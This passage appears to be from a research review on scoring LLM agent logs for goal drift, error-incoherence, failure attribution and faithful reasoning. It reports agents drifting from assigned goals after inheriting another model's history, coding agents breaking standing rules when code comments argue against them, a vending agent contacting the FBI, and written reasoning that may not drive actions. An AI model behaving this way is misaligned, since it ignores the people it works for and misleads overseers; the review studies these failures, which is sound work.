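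However, goal support, the proportion of actions that serve the assigned goal, would miss drift through inaction, because failing to sell a stock leaves no action to score. The hierarchy could reveal the omission only if the coder listed selling the old shares as a subgoal, which would then have no attempt under it. The prompt for goal switching includes this step, but many real instructions leave such steps unstated.

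### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their score depends on where the agent's money is at time t:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

The Bs are the amounts of money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, in stocks that suit the competing goal, and in total. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike the earlier action score, which is cumulative, this score returns to 0 if the agent fully corrects itself.

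The newer models stayed at or very near zero drift through 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model continue from the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, with profit still set as the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

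A record of bad actions earlier in a run can apparently lead an agent away from even a clear goal. Arike and colleagues had seen a hint of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted from its goal through action when it continued its own runs, but it sometimes did when it continued runs by GPT-4o mini.

Some of the inherited drift comes from old purchases that the new model failed to reverse. In the 32-step version, models consistently spent new money on the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. If a model inherits $100 of the wrong stocks and invests $10 in the right ones in each of ten quarters, its drift score ends at 0.5, although goal support for its own actions is 1. Menon and colleagues call this drift because their prompt explicitly tells the agent to use its entire budget, including the shares it holds. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when they left out that instruction,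 so unclear instructions explain part of the result.

A goal hierarchy of the whole log would show that the goal was lost before the takeover. It could also distinguish a model that adopted the wrong goal from one that kept the right goal but didn't do a necessary task.

How well a model followed its system prompt did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. For example, Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, but it inherited drift easily.

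The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but was pressured to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. An agent that drifts in this test treats the sickest patients first, so a low drift score does not necessarily indicate good behaviour.

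### Drift in coding work

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) criticises the trading experiments for relying on adversarial pressure, a choice between only two goals, and an artificial score with no measured consequences. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic work but keeps the adversarial pressure and the choice between two goals. The agents carried out 12 coding requests under a standing rule, such as a requirement to export user records without anonymising them. Comments in the code argued against the rule, and an automatic text search checked whether the agents had broken it.

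GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules more readily when the comments cited security or privacy than when they cited convenience or usefulness. In one experiment, the comments gave security as a reason to break a rule meant to make the code faster. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in every run. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes broke a privacy rule under pressure.

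The text search works because the researchers know which line of code breaks the rule. A goal hierarchy would probably miss these violations, since exporting the records in the wrong form still serves the user's request for an export. The scorer would need to check each action against a separate list of rules.

Drift may be much rarer when nobody tries to cause it. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents based on four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, build 3D browser games from written specifications. The development logs showed that the agents rarely lost track of the goal in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. Tests that apply pressure can show how an agent might drift, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

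### Losing the goal or losing what it refers to

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal no longer guides the agent, from binding drift, in which the agent still has the goal but has lost the link between it and the thing it is about. If a user tells an agent to repair the login on a test website, forgetting the repair would be commitment drift, while carefully repairing the login on the live website instead would be binding drift.

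Arjmandi tested the distinction with an agent that plays simple interactive games. Ordinary code, not the language model, determines what the agent may treat as true. One component stores a plan that the model can read, and another repeatedly shows the model which objects its goals concern. Arjmandi can switch off either component.

With the plan store switched off, there is no plan to measure drift against, so the program computes the plan the full system would have made but doesn't show it to the model. It counts an action as abandonment if both the action and its target differ from the plan, and as a binding error if the agent takes the planned action on the wrong object.

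Abandonment was 0 with both components on and with only the object reminders off, but rose to 1 with only the plan store off. Binding errors were 0 in all three conditions. With both components off, the agent never got far enough to have a plan, so the scores were undefined.

Abandonment rose from 0 to 1, but the experiment almost guaranteed a rise, because without the plan store the model can't see the plan and gets no credit for pursuing the same goal in another way. The score of 1 also comes from only two runs of one game, since a third run had nothing to measure. The design may also have made binding errors impossible, because code determines which object an action hits and catches mistakes. Arjmandi acknowledges that the experiment isolates only commitment drift and that no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

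The distinction is still useful for scoring logs. This test needs a full reference plan, whereas a goal hierarchy needs only the assigned goal and would allow the agent to take a different route to it. Commitment drift should appear in the hierarchy as a series of actions with no motivational path from the goal. The hierarchy would probably not reveal binding drift, because the agent repairs the wrong site in order to carry out the user's instruction. A record of facts could reveal the error if it included which site the user meant.

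### Consistent errors and scattered errors

The error-incoherence measure that Hägele and colleagues use in *The Hot Mess of AI* compares separate runs instead of looking for departures from a goal within one run. Its formula is

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{Variance}}{\sum \left( \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \right)}$$

The sums run over all tasks, and the denominator is the total error. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result, and variance is the scatter of individual results around that average.

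Agents made more scattered errors when they took more actions, and task difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain this. Among attempts at the same task, those with more actions than the median had more scattered errors, although they scored about as well. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors tended to be more scattered, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, but an agent that acts in the world can seldom undo its actions and try again.

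Critics objected that this is not what people usually mean by incoherence. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while an excellent agent can score close to 1 if its few errors are random. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word had caused confusion and now use the narrower term "error-incoherence". In a revised summary, they explain that they are mainly interested in what errors look like, not how often they occur. They stand by the comparison with industrial accidents.

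The measure can differ greatly from coherence in the story sense. In a small example, two agents each attempt the same repair four times, and four tests check the result. The first agent does a little of the repair, passes one test, and then switches to tidying files, in exactly the same way every time. The second agent chooses a different sound plan on each attempt and works on the repair throughout, but runs out of time with one test still failing, a different one each time. The table uses the squared-error version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues applied to coding tasks.

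| | Wanders identically | Tries different sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests failed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bias² | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.75 |
| Goal support, if a fifth of the wanderer's actions serve the repair | 0.2 | 1 |

The wandering agent has perfectly coherent errors, while the agent that never left its goal looks like a hot mess. The figure of 0.75 is also simply the second agent's pass rate. For a test that an agent passes with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is

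$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

If the second agent had passed every test, it would have had no error to divide, no matter how much its plans varied. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that explores several routes may even cope better with obstacles, and they let developers leave consistency of paths out of the overall reliability score.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. If a model gives its most common answer in a share m of samples and the correct answer in a share c, error-incoherence for that question is roughly

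$$\frac{1-m}{1-c}$$

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, because its most common answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125. The measure can therefore rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model changes its answer less often.

Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two samples disagree, to three families of models. On the hardest fifth of a general knowledge test, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are more incoherent on hard questions. The result doesn't obviously explain why incoherence rises with longer reasoning, though, since models tend to be less accurate on the questions they reason about longest.

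Their own method looks for answers that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. They asked each model each of 175 clear questions 20 times, and an LLM judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Unlike error-incoherence, this method doesn't require a correct answer or a known goal. However, the researchers tested it on single questions, not on agents at work.

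Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests. The measure also can't show whether the agent kept its goal in an individual run. Researchers could check this by building a goal hierarchy from that run's log.

### Comparing actions with the best possible ones

In a small enough world, researchers can calculate the best action at every step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not need to explore. The main score was the share of its moves that lay on a shortest path.

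This share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids with no inner walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The goal was the same throughout, so the lower scores on harder grids more likely reflect limited ability than weaker commitment.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

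In a score based only on the best moves, a step towards the useless key counts the same as any other wrong turn. A goal hierarchy could separate the two, because an agent that takes a wrong turn may still be trying to reach the goal square, while fetching the useless key serves a different purpose. The scorer would need evidence of that purpose, either in the agent's reasoning or in a series of moves towards the key.

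An agent can also make a bad move because it is mistaken about where things are. To examine this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model started reasoning, the probes identified the contents of roughly 70% to 75% of squares. They recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but were worse at finding walls.

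On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid that the probes decoded. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from the agent's inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Chance probably accounts for some of these matches, because several directions can lie on a shortest path when there are few walls. The share ranged from 37.4% in mazes, where only one direction is right, to 88.4% on the most open grids where the agent made any mistakes.

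This comparison resembles the two records proposed for detecting stale beliefs, one of the facts and one of what the agent believes. Here, the second record comes from the model's internal activity instead of its text, so it could reveal a mistaken belief the agent never wrote down. But the probes don't establish that the model uses the information they detect. When the researchers altered the internal activity as if the agent or the goal square had moved, the model's choices changed only if every layer was altered at once.

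The method also requires a known goal and a complete map, which most real tasks lack. For example, nobody can calculate the best next action for the shop agent that took up local history. A goal hierarchy requires only evidence that the agent meant its action to serve the goal, so researchers can use one without knowing the best action.

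## Can causal graphs of agent runs identify the steps that mattered?

When an agent's run fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and they usually look for the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If Y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the target in a failed run τ is

$$t^{*} = \min \{\, t : Y(\tau[t \leftarrow \text{corrected}]) = 1 \,\}$$

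where the brackets mean that somebody has put step t right and the run has continued from there.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieved a table. At step 16 another agent misread it, leaving out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and including the film just below it. This was the decisive error, although the wrong answer only appeared at step 19, when the system reported five shared films instead of six.

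A story coder's necessity test is the same kind of what-if question as the one used in failure attribution. The coder imagines that an event never happened, while someone attributing a failure imagines that a step was done properly. Failure attribution also deals with only one effect, the failure of the run, whereas the coder tests many pairs of events. Story coders must rely on judgment because they can't rerun the farmer's afternoon without the stone. Researchers can rerun an agent, at least in principle, but most attribution tools also rely on judgment.

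The definition depends heavily on what counts as a correction. Handing the agent a full solution at step 1 would rescue almost any run, and so would replacing its last step with the right answer. Each correction therefore has to be a small change that the agent could have made at the time. The definition also has trouble with two independent mistakes, as with the house in the path of two fires. If the rest of the log stays fixed, correcting either mistake alone doesn't save the run, so neither counts as decisive.

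Developers built most of the tools below for multi-agent systems and tested them on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Automatically assembled systems produced 126 of the runs, and a hand-built system produced the other 58, which tend to be longer. Human experts agreed on the decisive step in each run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a tool identifies the exact step the experts chose, while agent accuracy only requires it to identify the right agent. For a single agent, only step accuracy is informative.

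The experts' labels are also judgments. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a tool can be marked wrong for naming a step other than the labeled one, even when that step would have been an equally good place to repair the run.

### Where the links come from

Many attribution tools first draw a graph of the run. The links can come from several sources, including data flow, which is the information passed from step to step. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) prompts agents to indicate which earlier results they are using and draws an arrow whenever one piece of information explicitly cites another. In the paper's example, outdated data from step 2 passes through steps 6, 9 and 13, and a contradiction appears only at step 18. Following the arrows back from step 18 leads to step 2.

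GraphTracer's graphs have about 2.5 links per node, which gives a mean connectivity of 5, roughly twice that of "The Farmer and the Donkey". But GraphTracer leaves out any information that no later step uses, while a story coder keeps such events and scores them zero, so the higher connectivity doesn't mean the runs are more coherent than the story.

Data flow can miss causes and suggest false ones. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both errors. A search that returns nothing passes no content to later steps, but it may lead the agent to abandon the right folder. A long file may add thousands of words to the context without changing anything the agent does. The necessity test would handle both cases correctly, because it concerns what would have happened without the step rather than what was copied from it.

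Data flow captures part of how agents choose their next step. In He and colleagues' study of coding agents, when an agent turned to something it had not visited before, an earlier tool output had already mentioned it 69% of the time. But agents saw mentions of about 50 files per run and opened only six or seven, so a mention alone is weak evidence of a link.

A second source of links is the rules of the software that runs the agents. In DeFA, the tool that Deng and colleagues built, a language model works out these rules from the format of the messages. An ordinary program then applies them, for example by joining each tool request to its result. These links should be dependable, but they show only that a result answered a request, not why the agent made the request.

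A language model can also infer links by reading the log. DeFA uses one to find steps that rely on earlier conclusions or instructions. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a tool that divides a log into subtasks, the agents working on each subtask, and their individual steps. For links between subtasks or between agents, the model describes how a fault in one could have produced an anomaly in the other. CHIEF is the closest of these methods to story coding and has a similar weakness, since the model may infer a connection that isn't there. Wang and colleagues warn that such hallucinated links can distort the final diagnosis.

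A tool can find faulty steps well without identifying causal links. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) simply links each step to the next and trains a model on the resulting graphs. On the paper's test runs, the model found the faulty step 63.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. Good accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a graph's links are causal, because a model can learn what faulty steps and their neighbours tend to look like.

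### How often do the tools find the right step?

GraphTracer uses its graphs mainly to produce training examples. It takes successful runs, corrupts a piece of information that many later steps rely on, and reruns the affected part. If the run then fails, the error is known to be where the information was corrupted. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on these examples and on natural failures.

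CHIEF needs no training. For each subtask, a language model writes the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF then works backwards from the end of the run to find subtasks that fell short, and searches them for the responsible agent and step. It rules out any step whose error the agents later corrected.

DeFA first picks out suspicious steps, then traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Finally, a language model judges which correction would have turned failure into success, but DeFA never runs the corrected version.

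| Tool | Runs tested | Step accuracy | Best alternative in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTracer | Hand-built system | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | Automatically assembled systems | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| CHIEF | Hand-built system | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| CHIEF | Automatically assembled systems | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | Both kinds together | 52.7% | 43.5% |

The GraphTracer and CHIEF figures come from tests in which the tools also received the task's correct answer. The DeFA study used a newer language model and did not test the other two tools, so its figure is not directly comparable with theirs.

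Some of the differences are tiny. On the hand-built system, CHIEF leads GraphTracer by less than one run out of 58. FAMAS, which beat them both there, replays the task many times and looks for steps that occur more often in failures. It found the labelled step in 24 of the 58 runs, compared with 17 for CHIEF, but used nearly eight times as much text. On the automatically assembled systems, it found the labelled step in only 23.8% of runs.

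The graphs themselves seem to help. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between suspicious steps but let the model see the same steps and evidence, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Giving a model CHIEF's graph without the rest of the procedure raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%, so more structure is not always easier to use.

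Long runs remain a serious problem. DeFA's step accuracy was only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps, although it still beat the alternatives. Runs of 1,000 steps are far outside the tested range. DeFA reached 80.3% on a newer set of runs in which researchers had planted most of the errors, but many of those runs were short.

A diagnosis can be useful even if it doesn't identify exactly the right step. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's reports into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, success on new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own failure analysis.

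### Changing a step and running the rest

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that judgment is not enough to attribute an agent's failure to earlier steps. Researchers can run the counterfactual by replay, restoring the run to a saved point, changing one step, and letting the agent continue.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, built a tool around this idea. For each step before the last in a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The step's causal responsibility score is

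$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} Y(\tau[i \leftarrow s_i^{(k)}])$$

which is 1 if at least one corrected version succeeds and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the smallest.

The CausalFlow paper measures how many failed runs CausalFlow could repair, compared with two methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The paper does not test it on Who&When.

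| Task | Failures CausalFlow repaired | Failures the better alternative repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Difficult web questions | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| Medical web research | 44.5% | 6.7% |

Overall it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. These numbers are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because the researchers ran the corrected version only for the Python programs. For the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. The correction prompt also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the difficult web questions but did not fall on mathematics or programming.

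The high repair rate in mathematics is also partly due to lower initial accuracy. CausalFlow requires the agent to record its work in a fixed format, which lowered its accuracy before repairs to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary agent. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

Replay is also harder to interpret when an agent's later steps vary at random. Suppose an unchanged agent, restarted from step 40, would succeed 30% of the time. Three attempts would produce at least one success 66% of the time, even if the corrections at step 40 did nothing. Researchers need to replay the original version too and compare the average success rates.

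### A replay study that found no decisive steps

He and colleagues made this comparison in the most careful of these studies. They define the effect of replacing action a at step t with another action a′ as

$$\theta_t(a, a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y_{A_t = a'} - Y_{A_t = a} \mid \tau_{1:t-1} \right]$$

Here Y is the final result, A_t is the action at step t, and the last symbol stands for everything before that step. The formula gives the average change in the result if the action were replaced and the earlier history stayed the same. For example, an effect of 0.2 on success means the replacement would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

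In the full study's 499 runs, a coding agent using GPT-5.5 read a description of a software problem and had to find the files that needed changing. The researchers chose this task because they could restore the environment exactly and check the answer. When they repeated 100 actions three times each, each action gave the same result every time. They defined Y as the share of the correct files that the agent found.

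They replayed 38 of the runs from five evenly spaced points each, eight times per point. If the agent's next action varied between replays, they estimated an effect from the change in the average result between neighbouring points. If the agent always did the same thing, they substituted another action, executed it, and let the agent continue from the real output.

This took 1,901 replays and produced 190 estimated effects. About ten were significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple tests, designed to keep false alarms to about 10% of the reported findings.

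The steps may still have made a difference despite that result, because eight replays of each version could reveal only very large effects. If the measure were pass or fail, a single effect could survive the correction under a standard exact test only if one version succeeded all eight times and the other failed all eight. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 replays of each version, even without the correction. A share of files is a finer measure than pass or fail, but half of the measured points showed no variation between replays.

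The task also offered few chances to make a decisive mistake. The agent found every correct file in 94% of the 499 runs, so it could often recover from a poor step. He and colleagues found that the variation in results between replays depended mainly on the task, with no clear effect from the type of tool or the step's position in the run. Harder tasks, such as writing the repair or running a business for a year, could well have more decisive steps.

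Longer runs would take more computation to test and would be harder to interpret. Eight replays from every step of a 1,000-step run would require about 4 million further steps. Compaction, which is routine in long runs, is a more basic problem because it can remove text from the agent's context. He et al. show that their method fails if the lost text influenced the agent's actions, because the log is then no longer enough to work out what the agent knew. None of their runs involved compaction.

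### Why knowing the ending can mislead a judge

He and colleagues also tested LLM judges, which usually read a whole run before deciding which step mattered. They gave one judge the same instructions for 70 runs, once with the complete run and its result, and once with only the first 60% of the run and no result. With the complete run, the judge chose a later step in 59 cases and the same step in ten. Its average choice moved from about a fifth of the way through the run to three quarters. Two other judge models showed a similar shift on a smaller set of runs.

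Knowing how a run ended can hide an early cause. Suppose an agent finds the faulty file at step 10 in 90% of runs when it opens the right folder at step 3, but in only 20% when it opens the wrong one. Suppose also that it makes the repair if and only if it finds the file. Opening the right folder then raises the chance of success by 70 percentage points. But a judge who already knows that the agent found the file at step 10 also knows that the run will succeed, whichever folder the agent opened. Step 3 therefore seems to make no difference, so the judge gives step 10 all the credit.

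Comparing only runs that found the file can also be unfair. Agents that found it despite opening the wrong folder probably had easier tasks than agents that opened the right one, so the judge would be comparing easy tasks with harder ones. Statisticians therefore avoid holding fixed anything that the action under study may have affected.

The experiment probably exaggerates the size of this bias. A judge who sees only the first 60% of a run can't choose a step from the last 40%, even if the real mistake is there. Two judges who picked steps at random under these conditions would differ by 20% of the run's length on average. The observed difference was 54%, so this restriction doesn't explain all of it, but some of the later choices may have been correct. The experiment also hid the result and the later steps together, so it can't separate their effects, and only 19 of its 70 runs had failed.

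Two other papers also suggest this bias. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes "downstream contamination", in which later steps look more faulty than the original mistake because they inherit it. *ReplayRCA* cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, but close to chance on failures where replay can confirm the decisive step. Human annotators usually see the ending too, so their labels may share the bias. If so, a biased judge would score well against them.

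When the judge could see the complete run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a correct file, although such steps made up only 41% of the total. He and colleagues conclude that the judge was measuring relevance in meaning rather than causal effect.

Story coders also know the ending, and they use it to decide which events are on the causal chain. A coder who knows that the donkey ends up in the barn may be more likely to see earlier events as leading there.

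Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Later events should not influence an estimate of how much an action improved the agent's chances when it was taken, but they have to influence a judgment about what actually caused a particular failure. Someone who stopped reading the film example at step 16 could not know whether another agent would catch the misreading. Similarly, a story coder can't ask whether the cat's refusal depended on the farmer's request until the cat has refused.

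The scorer could assess an agent's goals in two passes. It would first use the log up to each action to decide what the action was for, then read on to see what the action led to.

### Did the step serve the goal?

Even a perfect replay study would measure how a step affected the result, not whether the step served the agent's goal. If researchers replayed the shop run without the festival history, which happened to attract customers, cash would probably be lower, so writing the history would count as a helpful step. Removing an enquiry to a supplier with no stock would have little or no effect on cash, although the agent made the enquiry to restock.

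The graph-building tools have a similar limitation. CHIEF comes closest to recording purposes, because it lists a goal for each subtask. But it uses these goals to find where the work fell short, and its developers did not test it on agents that had quietly adopted a different goal. A goal support score requires knowing which links are motivational, and none of the tools marks them.

Replay might still help if researchers changed the goal instead of the step. They could stop the shop agent just before it starts on the history, replace the instruction to maximise cash with an unrelated one, and see whether it writes the history anyway. If it wrote the history just as often, the original instruction was probably not the reason. The test would need care, because the rest of the log would still contain traces of the old goal, and an agent may carry on with whatever it was last doing. It would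 also take many replays, but only at the few points where the agent seems to change direction.

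## Can the scores be trusted when one model writes the log and another reads it?

Labelling a single 1,000-step run by hand could take hundreds of hours, so a language model will almost certainly have to do most of the reading. Another language model wrote the parts of the log that explain the agent's actions. The model reading the log may miss an inconsistency, and the model that wrote the explanations may have given reasons that had little to do with what the agent did.

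### Do models notice when a story stops making sense?

De Langis and colleagues tested models as readers using 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 for experiments on people, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. The two stories in a pair differ in only one passage, like the two versions of Mary's visit to the restaurant.

The researchers trained probes on a model's internal activity, at either the critical sentence or the end of the story, to tell the two versions apart. They also asked the models about each story's coherence. The table gives the accuracy of each method, where guessing would score 50%.

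| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |

Every model's internal activity at the critical sentence distinguished coherent from incoherent stories better than its later answers did. Llama 3.1 70B gave the most useful ratings, averaging 6.47 out of 7 for coherent stories and 4.61 for incoherent ones, but even the lower average was above the middle of the scale.

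The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers chose which sentence the probes examined. Nobody can do that for a log, so a judge has to check every step, and false alarms accumulate. Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged as odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of consistent steps would raise about 50 false alarms in a 1,000-step run with no drift.

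The contradiction involves the setting in ten of the pairs and a character's established trait in 15. Models were worse at noticing the trait contradictions. The researchers found no such difference in people, who took about 1.97 seconds to read the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1.91 seconds in the trait stories. But this is weak evidence about people, because the researchers did not test whether a contradiction slowed readers more in one kind of story than in the other.

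The models probably have this weakness because their training data covers general facts, such as that deserts are dry, while the fact that Mary doesn't eat meat appears only in the story. A changed goal resembles Mary's cheeseburger because tidying code and writing local history are normal things for an agent to do, and only the user's instruction makes them a departure. The vending machine agent that tried to contact the FBI about a daily fee would have looked strange under almost any instruction. A judge with this weakness would therefore tend to catch bizarre behaviour and miss drift into ordinary-looking work.

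Judges also have to recognise when a contradiction has an innocent explanation. In a third version of Mary's story, her friend Joan has overheard people talking about some other vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. Probes could separate this version from the incoherent one only 41% to 64% of the time, and they were also close to chance at separating it from the ordinary coherent one. The second result counts against the researchers' suspicion that the models register surprise rather than contradiction, because a detector of surprise should have separated those two versions. Joan's mistake explains the contradiction in the story, just as a new instruction from the user makes a change of direction in a log legitimate.

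All six models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and current models probably do much better on stories this short. The best judge in OSWorld-Pro was nearly as good as people at matching steps to subgoals, although it chose from a prepared list.

### Unfinished actions and missing links

Someone who scores a log also has to know which actions are complete. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and 16 stories. After reading that Lena "ran" down the stairs, both models and people usually agreed that she was downstairs. After reading that she "was running" down the stairs, people accepted 71% of the time that she was not downstairs, while the models accepted this only 18% of the time.

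The same stories ended with a surprise, such as a loud noise, and the researchers asked what had caused it. One possible cause was Rob's dishwashing. Both models and people blamed the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them than if he "washed" them, but most models did so less often than people. Larger models came closer to human answers on this question, but not on whether an action was complete.

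Agents often write lines like "running the tests now". If compaction removes what happened next, a judge might record that the tests finished, or even passed, when they didn't. Later steps that relied on the tests would then look sound. The judge can avoid this by accepting facts only from tool results.

*Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding* (Sun, Chao and Li, 2023) directly compares the causal links that models and people find in stories. The models read five-sentence stories and listed the causal links between sentences. ChatGPT-3.5, the best of the four models, agreed with human annotators on 74% of sentence pairs in one collection of stories. In another, it scored 61 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its links that people had also drawn with the share of people's links that it found. Models have improved in the three years since, so these numbers are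 a poor guide to current ones.

In one of their examples, ChatGPT made an error that can't be found by checking only the links it drew. A man lies down for a nap, his cat jumps on his stomach, he wakes up, he pets the cat, and the cat naps with him. Every link ChatGPT drew matched the human annotations, but it left out the link from the man's waking to his petting the cat. The necessity test requires that link because he wouldn't have petted the cat if he had stayed asleep.

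### Did the stated reason drive the action?

Even a perfect reader could get the wrong score if the model that writes the log is unreliable. In the shop run with the replaced goal, the agent decided that the town ought to have a history of its festival. Suppose the log had instead contained the line "A history will bring people to the machine, therefore I will write one." The agent's actions would be the same, but the coder could connect all of them to the goal of making money, and goal support would rise from 0.4 to 1.

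That line might be the real reason for the agent's choice, or it might be a plausible sentence that had no effect on the choice. The log would look the same either way. This sort of wording also influences people. Sun, Chao and Li cite a finding that readers remember the second of two events better when a causal connective joins it to the first.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tried to measure whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question, and Khanzadeh then replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one and had it continue from there. A second model compared the original answer a with the new answer a*. The score is

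$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^{*})$$

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the contradiction made almost no difference. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of cases for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause climate change and still reached nearly the same answer as before.

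The experiment doesn't establish Khanzadeh's conclusion that much of the reasoning is theatre. The agent often noticed the planted error in a later step and corrected it, and an agent that does this may be relying heavily on what it writes. The numbers are also uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall rate of 77% on 30 audits, and the percentages for the three subjects can't all come from a sample that small.

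The difference between subjects is still informative, because GPT-4o can answer a question about climate change from memory but has to work through a calculation. An agent at work falls between these cases. It can't know a supplier's price from training, so it has to use the log, but training may have given it strong habits about what to do next.

An agent that performs better when it writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily use the reasons it gives. *Bypassing the Rationale*, a study of models' internal activity, makes this point about written reasoning in general. The computation that determines the answer may happen elsewhere in the network while the model writes a fluent explanation.

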